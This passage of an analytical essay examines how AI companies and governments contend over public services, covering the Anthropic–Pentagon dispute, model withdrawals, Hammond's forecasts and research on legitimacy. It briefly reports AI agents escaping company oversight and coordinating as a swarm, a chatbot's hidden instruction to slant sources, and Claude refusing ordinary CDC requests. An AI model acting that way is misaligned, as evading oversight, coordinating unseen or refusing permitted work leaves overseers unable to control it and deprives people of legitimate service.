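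Schools depend on AI companies in a milder way. In December 2025 El Salvador agreed with Musk's AI company, xAI, to bring its Grok chatbot to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Estonia began giving ChatGPT to older secondary pupils in 2025 under an agreement with OpenAI. Either company could suspend the accounts, raise the price or retire the model. But each country's education ministry would still have its teachers, classrooms and exams, and could buy another company's chatbot or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Suddenly losing the service would disrupt many lessons, but it would do much more damage in a country that employed fewer teachers because it had the chatbot.

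A company that supplies schools with a chatbot also has the less visible power to decide what it tells children. Singh and Reuel mention that Grok 3's reasoning logs once showed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and withdrew the instruction. A ministry can't read every answer a chatbot will give before buying it, as it could read a textbook, and the company can change those answers overnight.

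Poorer countries have the least room to bargain. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) says governments such as India's want assured access to AI but also want to limit their dependence on foreign suppliers. Rich countries also depend on foreign suppliers. The European Union leads the world in regulating digital markets, but it relies on outside companies for core AI infrastructure, as Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) observes.

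Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, comes closer to private government than any of these. An American company runs the zone under a 2013 law that let investors set up areas with their own taxes, business regulations and civil courts, though Honduran criminal law still applies. Próspera isn't an AI company, but it tests whether a private body can keep governing powers that a state wants back.

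The Honduran congress repealed the law in 2022, and in 2024 the country's supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional. Próspera kept operating. It argued that Honduras had guaranteed its legal status for 50 years, and brought an international arbitration claim for about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of the country's annual economic output. Honduras could send in the police, but the possible bill deters it. That threat depends on treaties Honduras signed with other states and on foreign courts that would enforce an award. The company has no soldiers, and its power to resist the government comes almost entirely from law made by governments.

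### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In all these cases, a company had more power than a foreign or weak government. In 2026, Anthropic twice came into conflict with its own government.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes events that the two sides largely accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance while those terms were in force.

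In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with a Pentagon under-secretary for three months. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

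On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed how much the company already did for national security, but said that it could not in good conscience agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

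The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic made the technical argument that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets on its own. It also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance that AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law protected Americans less than it seemed to. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

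The government argued that a supplier should not have a veto over the armed forces. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department did not want to use AI for either purpose. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could manipulate its models to undermine the military's work, and that after the public quarrel the department could no longer trust the company.

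Each side had a good point about the other. If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the restrictions would hardly have affected it. But Amodei, unlike elected officials, does not answer to voters for how the army fights. If a private company decides which lawful operations are acceptable, it has taken over a small part of a government's job, whether or not it decides well.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with the company afterwards. Her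 ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

The ruling in the other case favoured the Pentagon. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, called the questions "novel and difficult" but refused to suspend the second designation. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that was open about its restrictions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United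 States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies may use it.

The two courts also saw Anthropic's practical power differently. Lin found that the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no back door to change it. The limits existed only in the contract. The Washington majority gave more weight to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models. Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic can't monitor or change a model that the military already has, but it decides how the next one will behave. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The company soon worked with the government to fix this, but the refusals show that a supplier's general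 settings can unintentionally interfere with a public body's work.

The Pentagon depended on Claude enough that, when it cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, it required the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months. Even the world's richest military needed time to replace a product it had just called a security risk. It could replace Claude because other companies had agreed to its terms, whereas the British government in 1773 had no other company with an army in Bengal that could replace the East India Company.

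Anthropic refused Hegseth's ultimatum and stayed in business. The First Amendment and judges protected it, and a company in China would not have had that protection. This makes Anthropic look much more like a citizen who defies the government than like a rival state.

### The order of 12 June

After the Pentagon stopped being a customer, the government showed that it could also stop Anthropic from serving anyone else. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July.

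The legal basis for this kind of control is unsettled. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any intention to require licences. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that this was in practice a licensing system. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the government's reasons are.

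The American government took two of the world's most capable AI models off the market with one order, whereas the British state needed 85 years to take back what it had given the East India Company. Anthropic could resist only by asking a court to intervene. The episode fairly clearly contradicts Bremmer's claim that no government can move fast enough to restrain these companies, at least for the government that has them within its borders.

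Other governments don't have that power, but the order affects them too. If an Estonian school had been using one of the two models, its pupils would have lost it for 19 days because of a decision in Washington, and neither Estonia nor Anthropic could have prevented it. A country that builds its public services on American AI depends on both the company that supplies it and the US government, which can give that company orders. The East India Company's subjects were in much the same position after 1773, when the company and the British government both had authority over them from London and they could not vote for either.

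## Will AI favour states or their rivals?

AI will probably help capable states more than it helps their rivals, and help rivals most where the state is already weak. The American government could withdraw two of Anthropic's best models with a single order, while the Lebanese government has struggled to regulate even Hezbollah's lender. Both countries are getting much the same AI, so its effect will depend heavily on what each government could already do.

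### Between a despotic state and an absent one

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between the state and society. They take the word "Leviathan" from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a state strong enough to keep the peace. They call a state that overpowers its people a "despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to keep order, protect rights or provide basic services an "absent Leviathan". The corridor lies between these two, where the state can enforce the law and people are organised well enough to restrain it.

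Bullock and colleagues give several reasons why the corridor is narrow. Governments and social movements keep trying to extend their power. The right balance also differs between countries, so one country can't simply copy another's institutions. New technology can upset a balance that took generations to reach. Factories, for example, brought large numbers of workers together, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted in the early twentieth century with social insurance and collective bargaining.

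Bullock and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence to help both states and their rivals. It would make surveillance cheaper, which would strengthen the state. But a new kind of organisation, with a few people and thousands of AI agents, might outcompete older institutions, including public ones. They explain what could go wrong in each case but don't predict which is more likely.

It also treats "society" as a single force, which hides the fact that fragmentation can weaken the state without making people freer. An organisation that escapes the state's control may rule its own people harshly, as Hayat Tahrir al-Sham did in Idlib, where residents protested against torture in its prisons.

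### Why cheaper bargaining might shrink the state

Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's two co-authors, does predict a direction for liberal democracies. His argument in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why companies exist. Hiring an outsider for every task involves the costs of finding someone, agreeing a price and checking the work, which economists call transaction costs. When they are high, employing people and giving them orders is cheaper. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons, because they can often settle a problem more cheaply than thousands of people could by bargaining.

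Suppose a factory's smoke bothers 200 households, and each would pay up to $50 towards a filter that costs $6,000. The filter is worth $10,000 to them in total, so it is worth buying. But if organising the deal costs $30 per household, the total cost rises to $12,000 and the deal fails. A government can solve the problem by taxing the smoke. If AI agents cut the cost of organising to $3 per household, the total cost is only $6,600, and the households could buy the filter without the government stepping in.

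The example leaves out free riding. Even if AI agents make negotiation easy, any household can refuse to pay and still breathe the cleaner air. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI could also help people bind themselves to agreements, but someone still has to bring unwilling people into the agreement or make them pay. Easier bargaining therefore removes only part of the case for a state where public goods are concerned.

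Lower transaction costs can also enlarge a government. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, and the bureaucracy grew as these connections let politicians monitor distant officials. AI could also help a modern ministry grow by making its officials easier to monitor.

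Hammond nevertheless expects a "net weakening" of liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because private organisations will adopt AI faster and face fewer legal limits. He imagines a nearly perfect AI lie detector. A suspect could refuse the test under the American constitution, but an employer could secretly analyse a worker's face. But governments can get around some of these limits by buying data from private companies, so private surveillance can add to the state's power.

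Hammond's comparison of Switzerland and Afghanistan is useful because it shows that not all decentralisation is fragmentation. Switzerland gives its 26 cantons a great deal of autonomy under a common legal order. In Afghanistan, the state's weakness allowed the Taliban to provide order themselves. Hammond wants AI to lead to something closer to Switzerland, but doubts it will if governments fail to adapt.

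### The taxi example

In the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond uses taxis to show how a public function can move into private hands. Cities used to regulate taxis through licences, partly because passengers couldn't judge a driver they didn't know. Apps such as Uber then matched drivers with passengers, tracked each trip and collected ratings. According to Hammond, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90% to 10% in five years. Most of the drivers were already private. Hammond focuses on how competing companies took over much of the quality checking and price setting that a public commission had done.

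In 2018 New York City froze new licences for most ride-hailing cars, and it then set minimum pay for their drivers. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, calls ride-hailing the most litigated case of management by algorithm and describes how courts and regulators in rich countries have begun to respond. The companies won the customers but stayed subject to the city's laws, so the example is good evidence that software can displace an old system of regulation, but not that it can displace a government.

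### Hammond's forecasts after three years

In September 2023 Hammond predicted that, if the American government hardly changed, companies would use language models for paperwork between 2024 and 2027, and the news media and Hollywood would be the first to fight AI. Both predictions were right, although Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when he made them. In April 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that coding agents had upended the software industry.

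Hammond also expected AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers, in a repeat of the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026 without the company noticing at the time. *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* (Basu) describes a breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of agents that were supposed to work independently found ways to communicate and acted as a swarm. Hammond was right that companies would lose control of some agents, but these incidents are not clearly the spreading infection he expected.

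His prediction of a global rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications was too strong. Many governments have instead subsidised domestic data centres and required companies to keep data within the country, according to *AI's Political Impact*.

Some of what Hammond forecast for 2028 to 2031 has come early. He expected the US government to require safety evaluations of the most powerful models, and in 2026 it was already restricting releases through a nominally voluntary system. But Görgen also reports that AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on 29 September that gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The panic Hammond pictured in Congress has not happened yet, though some members are alarmed. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted two who wanted urgent action, one of whom called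 for a ban on superintelligence.

The escaped agents of 2026 cast doubt on Hammond's forecast that AI would become easier to control as it grew more powerful, though the forecast runs until 2031 and could still prove right.

Hammond's most important predictions about state power can't be tested for years. He expected American regulators to lose track of the economy between 2032 and 2035, while tax revenue fell and private AI judges took over much of the work of the courts. Between 2036 and 2039, families would leave public schools for AI tutors and neighbourhoods would buy their own surveillance drones. After 2040, he expected America to be a failed state apart from some scattered self-governing places. His record so far is good, but mostly on technology, so it lends little support to these political forecasts. The government's willingness to withdraw a company's models in 2026 counts slightly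 against them.

### A clinic with half the clinicians

How much AI helps an organisation depends on what the organisation lacks. For example, a hypothetical movement provides healthcare to 100,000 people, who each have four consultations a year. If one clinician can handle 6,000 consultations a year, the movement needs 67 clinicians for the 400,000 consultations. All these numbers are illustrative assumptions.

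Suppose AI handles 60% of the consultations, with one clinician supervising every 30,000. The 240,000 AI consultations need eight supervisors, and the other 160,000 still need 27 clinicians. The total number of clinicians falls from 67 to 35.

The result depends on how closely the supervisors check the AI. If an ordinary consultation takes 15 minutes, a supervisor covering 30,000 a year has three minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary but not to question the patient. If proper checking took half as long as a consultation, each supervisor could cover only 12,000.

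| Assumptions | Clinicians seeing patients | Supervisors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| AI handles 60%, quick checks | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| AI handles 60%, slower checks | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| AI handles 30%, quick checks | 47 | 4 | 51 |

No trial has yet justified the 60% figure. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, a clinician still saw every patient.

Halving the number of clinicians would not halve the budget, since drugs, tests, buildings and security would cost the same. If each clinician cost $10,000 a year and everything else cost $1 million, the total would fall 19%, from $1.67 million to $1.35 million.

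An organisation that has money but can't find staff would gain much more. With 35 clinicians, the movement could serve 52,500 people without AI and 100,000 with it. An armed group may find it especially hard to recruit doctors, because few want to work for one and it has to trust those who do. A health ministry that has enough doctors but lacks medicine would gain less. But ministries in many poor countries are also short of doctors, and they could use AI to reach villages where a movement now has the only clinic.

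### When cheap services weaken a movement

Cheap AI could raise either side of Berman and Laitin's loyalty condition, S ≥ O + R, by making the group's own services (S) or life outside the group (O) more valuable. Nobody has tested the condition on AI services, so this is an inference.

The member in the earlier example has S at $5,000 a year, O at $2,000 and a reward for betrayal (R) of $2,500. If the group adds a members-only AI clinic worth $800 a year to each member, S rises to $5,800, and the group can withstand a reward of up to $3,800 instead of $3,000. If only outsiders could use the clinic, O would rise to $2,800 instead. The limit would then fall to $2,200, which is less than the $2,500 reward, so this member would leave.

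A chatbot that anyone can use on a phone has a different effect, because the member doesn't have to leave the group to get it. Suppose lessons for the member's children accounted for $1,000 of the $5,000, and a free AI tutor now teaches the children equally well. The group can then threaten to withhold only the remaining $4,000, which is less than the $4,500 the member would get by leaving and informing, so the threat no longer deters the member from doing so.

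Cheap AI therefore strengthens groups that control access to it and weakens those that don't. A movement could forbid its members to use outside chatbots, as strict sects ban outside pleasures, but it would have trouble checking every phone. It could more easily withhold medicine, cash loans and places in its schools. So free AI is likely to weaken a movement's hold over people who want lessons or advice sooner than its hold over patients who need insulin.

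AI could also reduce a group's need for its members' help. If software replaced members in teaching the children, the group would save labour but could no longer use teaching to find out who is committed, so it might have to demand other sacrifices. Hammond makes the related point that the Taliban's repressive doctrines filter out people who want the benefits of membership without the sacrifices.

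A government that wanted to draw people away from such a movement would do best to offer AI services that anyone could use without registering. A member who had to show an identity card to use the state's AI tutor might reasonably fear that the police would see the records.

### Governments get AI too

A government can buy the same AI as anyone else, which is the simplest objection to Hammond's forecast. A state can even get ahead of private companies, as India did with its Unified Payments Interface, a government-provided payment system that private companies can build on. It carried about 70% of the country's digital payment volume in the 2023–24 financial year, according to *AI’s Political Impact*, and processed more than 12 billion transactions in December 2023. The system predates the current wave of AI, but it prevented a single company from controlling how Indians pay one another.

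Hammond himself offers Estonia as a model. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed its "government-as-API", which lets software deal directly with public services. He also warned that automated claims could overwhelm courts and regulators. He doubts whether the American government can reform in time, given procurement rules, lawsuits and how often the Senate blocks legislation. This is a good reason to expect bad public services in the United States, but a government that reforms slowly can still be quick to use export controls or the police.

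Governments also issue licences and control most organised force. Utah can stop an AI from writing prescriptions, and the police can seize a computer or arrest the people who run it. Cheap software has not made political scientists' usual question, who holds the monopoly of force, less important.

*A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, an essay in The New Atlantis, argues that cheap drones guided by AI could weaken that monopoly. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and hit bombers as far away as Siberia, and Israel used drones launched inside Iran to disable air defences. The essay predicts that rebels and terrorists will gain similar powers, and suggests that companies might take over territory, as the Hudson's Bay Company did in North America with the British Empire's authority. It also predicts that fragile states will break up while stronger states in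 Europe, North America and East Asia tighten their control.

Both of the main examples in The New Atlantis are attacks by states. Israel and Ukraine had intelligence services that could choose the targets and get the drones into place, which is much harder than buying the drones. The attacks prove that a cheap weapon can do great damage far behind the front. They are weaker evidence that a small militia could do the same, and The New Atlantis calls its forecast a thought experiment. The idea that AI will divide the world into stronger and weaker states is still persuasive, because it only requires militias to outfight governments that could barely hold their provinces before, not to match Israel.

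### How far chip controls reach

Governments can also restrict access to the computers that AI needs. Stead and Hobbs document that a few companies make most of the advanced chips and own most of the computing capacity. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018. *AI's Political Impact* points out that open-weight models do not remove countries' dependence on this hardware. A country can download a model, but running it at scale requires either data centres full of chips that the major powers control or a cloud company based in one of those powers.

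The qualification "at scale" is important because a government that wants to serve 50 million people would need a great many chips, while the movement in the clinic example needs very few. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight high-end chips. The movement's 240,000 AI consultations a year come to about 660 a day. If each lasted ten minutes and the clinic opened for ten hours a day, the server would have to handle about 11 at a time, and it could manage several times that number.

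Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and uses about 10 kilowatts of electricity. Export controls can make it hard to assemble 100,000 chips in one place, but they can't reliably prevent someone from smuggling eight. A smaller model with eight billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop, although it makes more mistakes.

A government also cannot recall an open-weight model. Anthropic could withdraw its models in June 2026 because customers used them through the company, but a militia with its own copy of a model could keep using it. The militia also wouldn't need the newest model for a clinic, since Penda's trial used one from 2024.

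The lag of a few months in open-weight models matters more in a contest over hacking or weapons than in teaching, where a rival using last year's model can still teach as well as it did before. According to Noahpinion, Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model in spring 2026 because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software, and planned to use it to repair critical systems before releasing it. A government that gets such a model first can fix its own systems before a rival can attack them.

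The supply of better open-weight models is also uncertain. The Chinese laboratories that publish the strongest ones could stop for commercial reasons or because their government told them to. Hammond expected the gap between open and private models to widen around 2030 as costs and legal risks grew. If he is right, chip controls and company secrecy will protect states fairly well against rivals with frontier AI, but they will do little to stop their rivals from running schools and clinics.

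### Where the state is already weak

A licence matters only if somebody can enforce it. In territory that an armed group fully controls, the health ministry can't inspect a clinic and the police can't seize its server, so the group can use an open-weight model however it likes. The government's AI may never reach the residents.

The World Bank is more hopeful about poor countries. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, told reporters that these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI (Daily Sabah, *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era*). The World Bank recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. A ministry with too few doctors could use them to advise nurses in remote clinics. But churches, phone companies and militias could afford the same tools.

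Poor infrastructure will hold back both states and their rivals. In sub-Saharan Africa, almost a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack secure internet access, according to The Corner's *World Bank sees AI as opportunity for developing countries to accelerate growth*. An organisation that already has generators, buildings and trusted local staff will be able to use AI sooner than one without them. In some places that organisation is the government, and in parts of Lebanon it has been Hezbollah. A government also has some power over services delivered through the phone network, since it usually licenses the network and can order the operator to switch it off.

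Weak governments also have to bargain with foreign AI companies. Before a company builds a data centre, it can ask for low taxes and cheap electricity and threaten to go elsewhere. India, for example, has promised foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047. The company can't easily move the data centre once it's built, so the government can then raise taxes or change the rules. *AI's Political Impact* calls this shift the "obsolescing bargain".

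A government may never gain bargaining power over a company that serves the country from abroad, because it has no data centre to tax or seize and its own clinics may stop working properly if the company leaves. Countries can build their own systems to avoid this, but *AI's Political Impact* argues that complete self-sufficiency is usually too expensive and often fails, because a domestic data centre still depends on foreign chips and software. It recommends instead using several suppliers, adopting open-weight models and bargaining jointly with other countries. Open-weight models would therefore make a government less dependent on a foreign company, although they would also let a militia defy that government.

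### The odds that a few people take control

The most explicit recent estimates concern extreme concentration of power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This would be a huge change, since according to Hadshar no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

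The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The figure needs adjusting for anyone who doubts either assumption. Suppose a reader sees a 60% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that developers solve alignment if it comes. The chance of both would be 30%, and the chance that both happen and a takeover follows would be about 7%. The reader's total estimate of the risk would be higher, because power might also concentrate without superintelligence.

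nonplus produced these numbers by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Breaking a forecast into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't add evidence. No country has gone through anything comparable, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate.

The ranking of the routes is more informative than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led only by the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports that reasoning, although the company obeyed the order, so the case doesn't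 show what the government would have done if it had refused.

These estimates are almost no help in judging how likely fragmentation is. The remaining 77% includes outcomes as different as healthy democracies and rival militias, and nonplus did not try to estimate the odds of either. If a president took control with an AI company's help, that would not be a victory for the state over its rivals in any sense that protects citizens, because the courts and the legislature would lose power along with everyone else.

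## What makes a provider of public services legitimate and accountable?

The quality of a public service doesn't determine whether its provider has a right to anyone's obedience, or what users can do when something goes wrong. A ruler who has sidelined the courts and the legislature can still run excellent hospitals, and a militia's clinic may be better than the health ministry's.

### Accepting an authority and owing it obedience

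Calling an authority legitimate can be a factual claim or a moral one. The factual claim is that people believe the authority has the right to rule, and researchers can try to measure that belief. The moral claim is true only if the authority really has that right. The two can differ, since people who hear only a dictator's propaganda may sincerely believe in his right to rule, and voters may despise a government they elected fairly.

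In Weber's account, people willingly obey an authority they consider legitimate, so it needs less coercion. This gives rulers a reason to care whether people consider them legitimate, and AI that made coercion easier would weaken that reason.

A survey can't establish that people have a moral duty to obey collective decisions. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, looks for arguments that people have this duty even when they would have preferred a different decision. He finds two kinds in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people". Input legitimacy comes from participation, because people have reason to obey laws they had a say in making. A government has output legitimacy when it solves problems that people can't solve alone or through the market.

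A majority can vote to mistreat a minority, and a government can get good results on average while treating some people terribly. Scharpf therefore counts individual rights and independent courts as part of governing for the people.

The political scientist Vivien Schmidt argues that legitimacy also depends on what happens between the vote and the result. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, she calls this "throughput" legitimacy and judges it by whether officials work competently and openly, answer for what they do and listen to the people affected. In her view, good procedure rarely makes up for bad results or for people having no say, but corrupt or biased procedure can discredit a government even when its policies work.

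A parallel provider's claim to legitimacy rests mostly on the services it delivers, since patients, for example, don't elect a clinic's owners. An ordinary clinic needs little further justification because it doesn't give people orders. It needs a stronger one once it can punish people, or once they depend on it so heavily that refusing them service would harm them about as much as a punishment.

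### Answering to someone who can act

Accountability is narrower than legitimacy. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, usually can't enforce a recommendation, but parliament can press the minister to act on it.

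Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only handing over information. A lender that published its credit model would be transparent, but no particular person or body would be obliged to examine the model or able to make the lender change it. A movement that consults residents before opening a clinic is inviting participation, but the consultation does not make it answerable for the clinic's mistakes afterwards.

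In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two things dissatisfied people can do. They can leave (exit), as a customer does by changing banks, or they can complain, protest or vote (voice). Defenders of private zones such as Próspera rely heavily on exit, arguing that residents who dislike the rules can move away. Exit is useful only if people have somewhere better to go, and voice is useful only if complaining is safe and somebody has a reason to listen.

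### Do good services make people accept their government?

Mcloughlin's (2014) review of the research, *When Does Service Delivery Improve the Legitimacy of a Fragile or Conflict-Affected State?*, found no simple link between better services and acceptance of a weak government, although aid agencies have often assumed one. The effect depended on what people expected, whether they thought services were distributed fairly and how they dealt with the provider. It also varied with the type of service and whether people credited the state for it.

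In Medellín, rapid improvements to services in poorer districts increased trust in the government, but the gain faded as residents began to take the services for granted. In Iraq, extending services to previously excluded groups reduced the state's overall gain in legitimacy. In other places, people credited charities with services that the government provided, because the charities advertised themselves better. Similarly, if a ministry teaches children through a company's branded chatbot, people could credit the company instead of the government.

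A randomised trial in 500 Afghan villages tested the assumption more directly. Some villages received a programme that combined better access to services with new, more democratic village institutions. *Reconstructing our understanding of the link between services and state legitimacy* (McCullough, Lacroix and Hennessey, 2020) reports that the programme improved people's opinions of the government, but the effect weakened towards the end. The programme did not make villagers more willing to accept the central government's authority over matters such as crime and the school curriculum.

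The Secure Livelihoods Research Consortium, a programme funded largely by Britain, surveyed more than 8,000 people in conflict-affected parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nepal, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Uganda, mostly in 2012 and again in 2015. Its researchers asked whether local and central government cared about people's opinions and shared their priorities. Because they questioned the same people twice, they could compare changes in each person's services with changes in that person's views of government.

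*Service delivery, public perceptions and state legitimacy* (Nixon and Mallett, 2017) found that easier access to services, such as a shorter journey to a clinic, generally made no difference to people's views of government. Bad experiences had a more consistent effect. In Nepal, Pakistan and Uganda, people who reported more problems with services than before thought less of their local government, and in Pakistan they also thought less of central government.

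Complaint procedures also seemed to improve people's opinions of government. People who had learned of more procedures since the first interview had a better opinion of local government in Nepal, Sri Lanka and Uganda, and of central government in Nepal and Sri Lanka. The procedures may not have caused this, because someone who is warming to the government may pay more attention to what it offers. The pattern was also absent in Pakistan and Congo.

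The evidence on fairness comes from longer interviews, because the survey did not measure it. In Pakistan, many people thought that aid went to those with political contacts. In Sri Lanka, where people regard welfare as a right, they resented officials who seemed to favour the well connected. One Sri Lankan man who had someone to complain to explained why he and his neighbours still did not challenge the local official: "If we do so, they will not include us in the upcoming programmes."

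In 2018 the consortium returned to Nepal, Pakistan and Uganda, re-interviewed 5,852 people and measured legitimacy more carefully. Its index gave equal weight to whether people thought the state used power lawfully, whether they thought disputed laws were justified, and whether they showed consent, for example by voting. Access to services again made no difference to legitimacy. Satisfaction was associated with higher legitimacy for only one of the three main services in each country: water in Nepal, health in Pakistan and education in Uganda.

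These links are weak. Those for water and health were significant only at the 10% level, and nine such tests would produce about one result at that level by chance even if satisfaction had no effect. The researchers also compared people at a single point in time, so respondents may have rated the state's schools more generously because they already approved of the state.

McCullough and colleagues think a service affects legitimacy when it reflects a wider dispute about who gets what. In the 1960s, Swat, now part of Pakistan, had 16 hospitals and free medicine for just under a million people. Tenants still took up arms against their landlords around 1970, because the dispute was over land. In the Sri Lankan farming area of Rajanganaya, the state began using some irrigation water as drinking water for the whole community. Rice farmers protested, although more people would benefit, because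 they believed the state's first duty was to them.

The explanation is plausible but still needs an independent test, because the researchers developed it partly to make sense of their own puzzling survey results. There is better evidence that bad treatment does more harm than extra provision does good, which matches Schmidt's argument about procedure. This finding suggests that a government could give everyone an excellent AI doctor and still lose support if it wrongly cut off a minority and ignored their complaints.

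Armed groups can benefit from fair procedure too. In interviews in Afghanistan's Nangarhar province in 2014 and 2015, some villagers said they welcomed the Taliban's influence because the group settled disputes effectively and wasn't corrupt. Their approval is evidence that they believed the Taliban was legitimate, but it doesn't show that the Taliban had a right to rule people who disagreed.

### One refused loan, three lenders

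Suppose a couple apply for a $1,500 loan to pay for their daughter's operation, which the hospital won't schedule without payment. An AI system confuses the father with a defaulter of the same name and refuses the loan, so the girl goes untreated. What the family can do about the mistake depends on who the lender is, even if the software is the same.

| | Government agency | Company | Armed group |
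|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give reasons? | The agency, usually by law | The company, where the law requires it | Nobody outside the group can insist |
| Who can reverse the refusal? | A senior official, a tribunal or a court | The company's staff, and sometimes a regulator or court | A commander |
| Who can lose their position? | Ministers, through elections or parliament | Directors, through shareholders | Commanders, through their superiors or a foreign patron |
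| Can the family leave? | Only if another lender will take them | Yes, if a competitor uses different data | Perhaps only by moving away |

The government column describes a state with elections and working courts. Even there, the family might not win its appeal until nine months later, when the operation can no longer help. The official who reviews the case may not know how the software works, and the software's supplier may say that the agency made the decision.

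The family's best hope with the company is exit. Borrowers can't vote the directors out, but they can apply to another lender, which may approve them. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 20% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of reliable borrowers would be refused by all three. If the lenders use the same AI model and the same records, they would all refuse the same borrowers, and the figure would be 20%.

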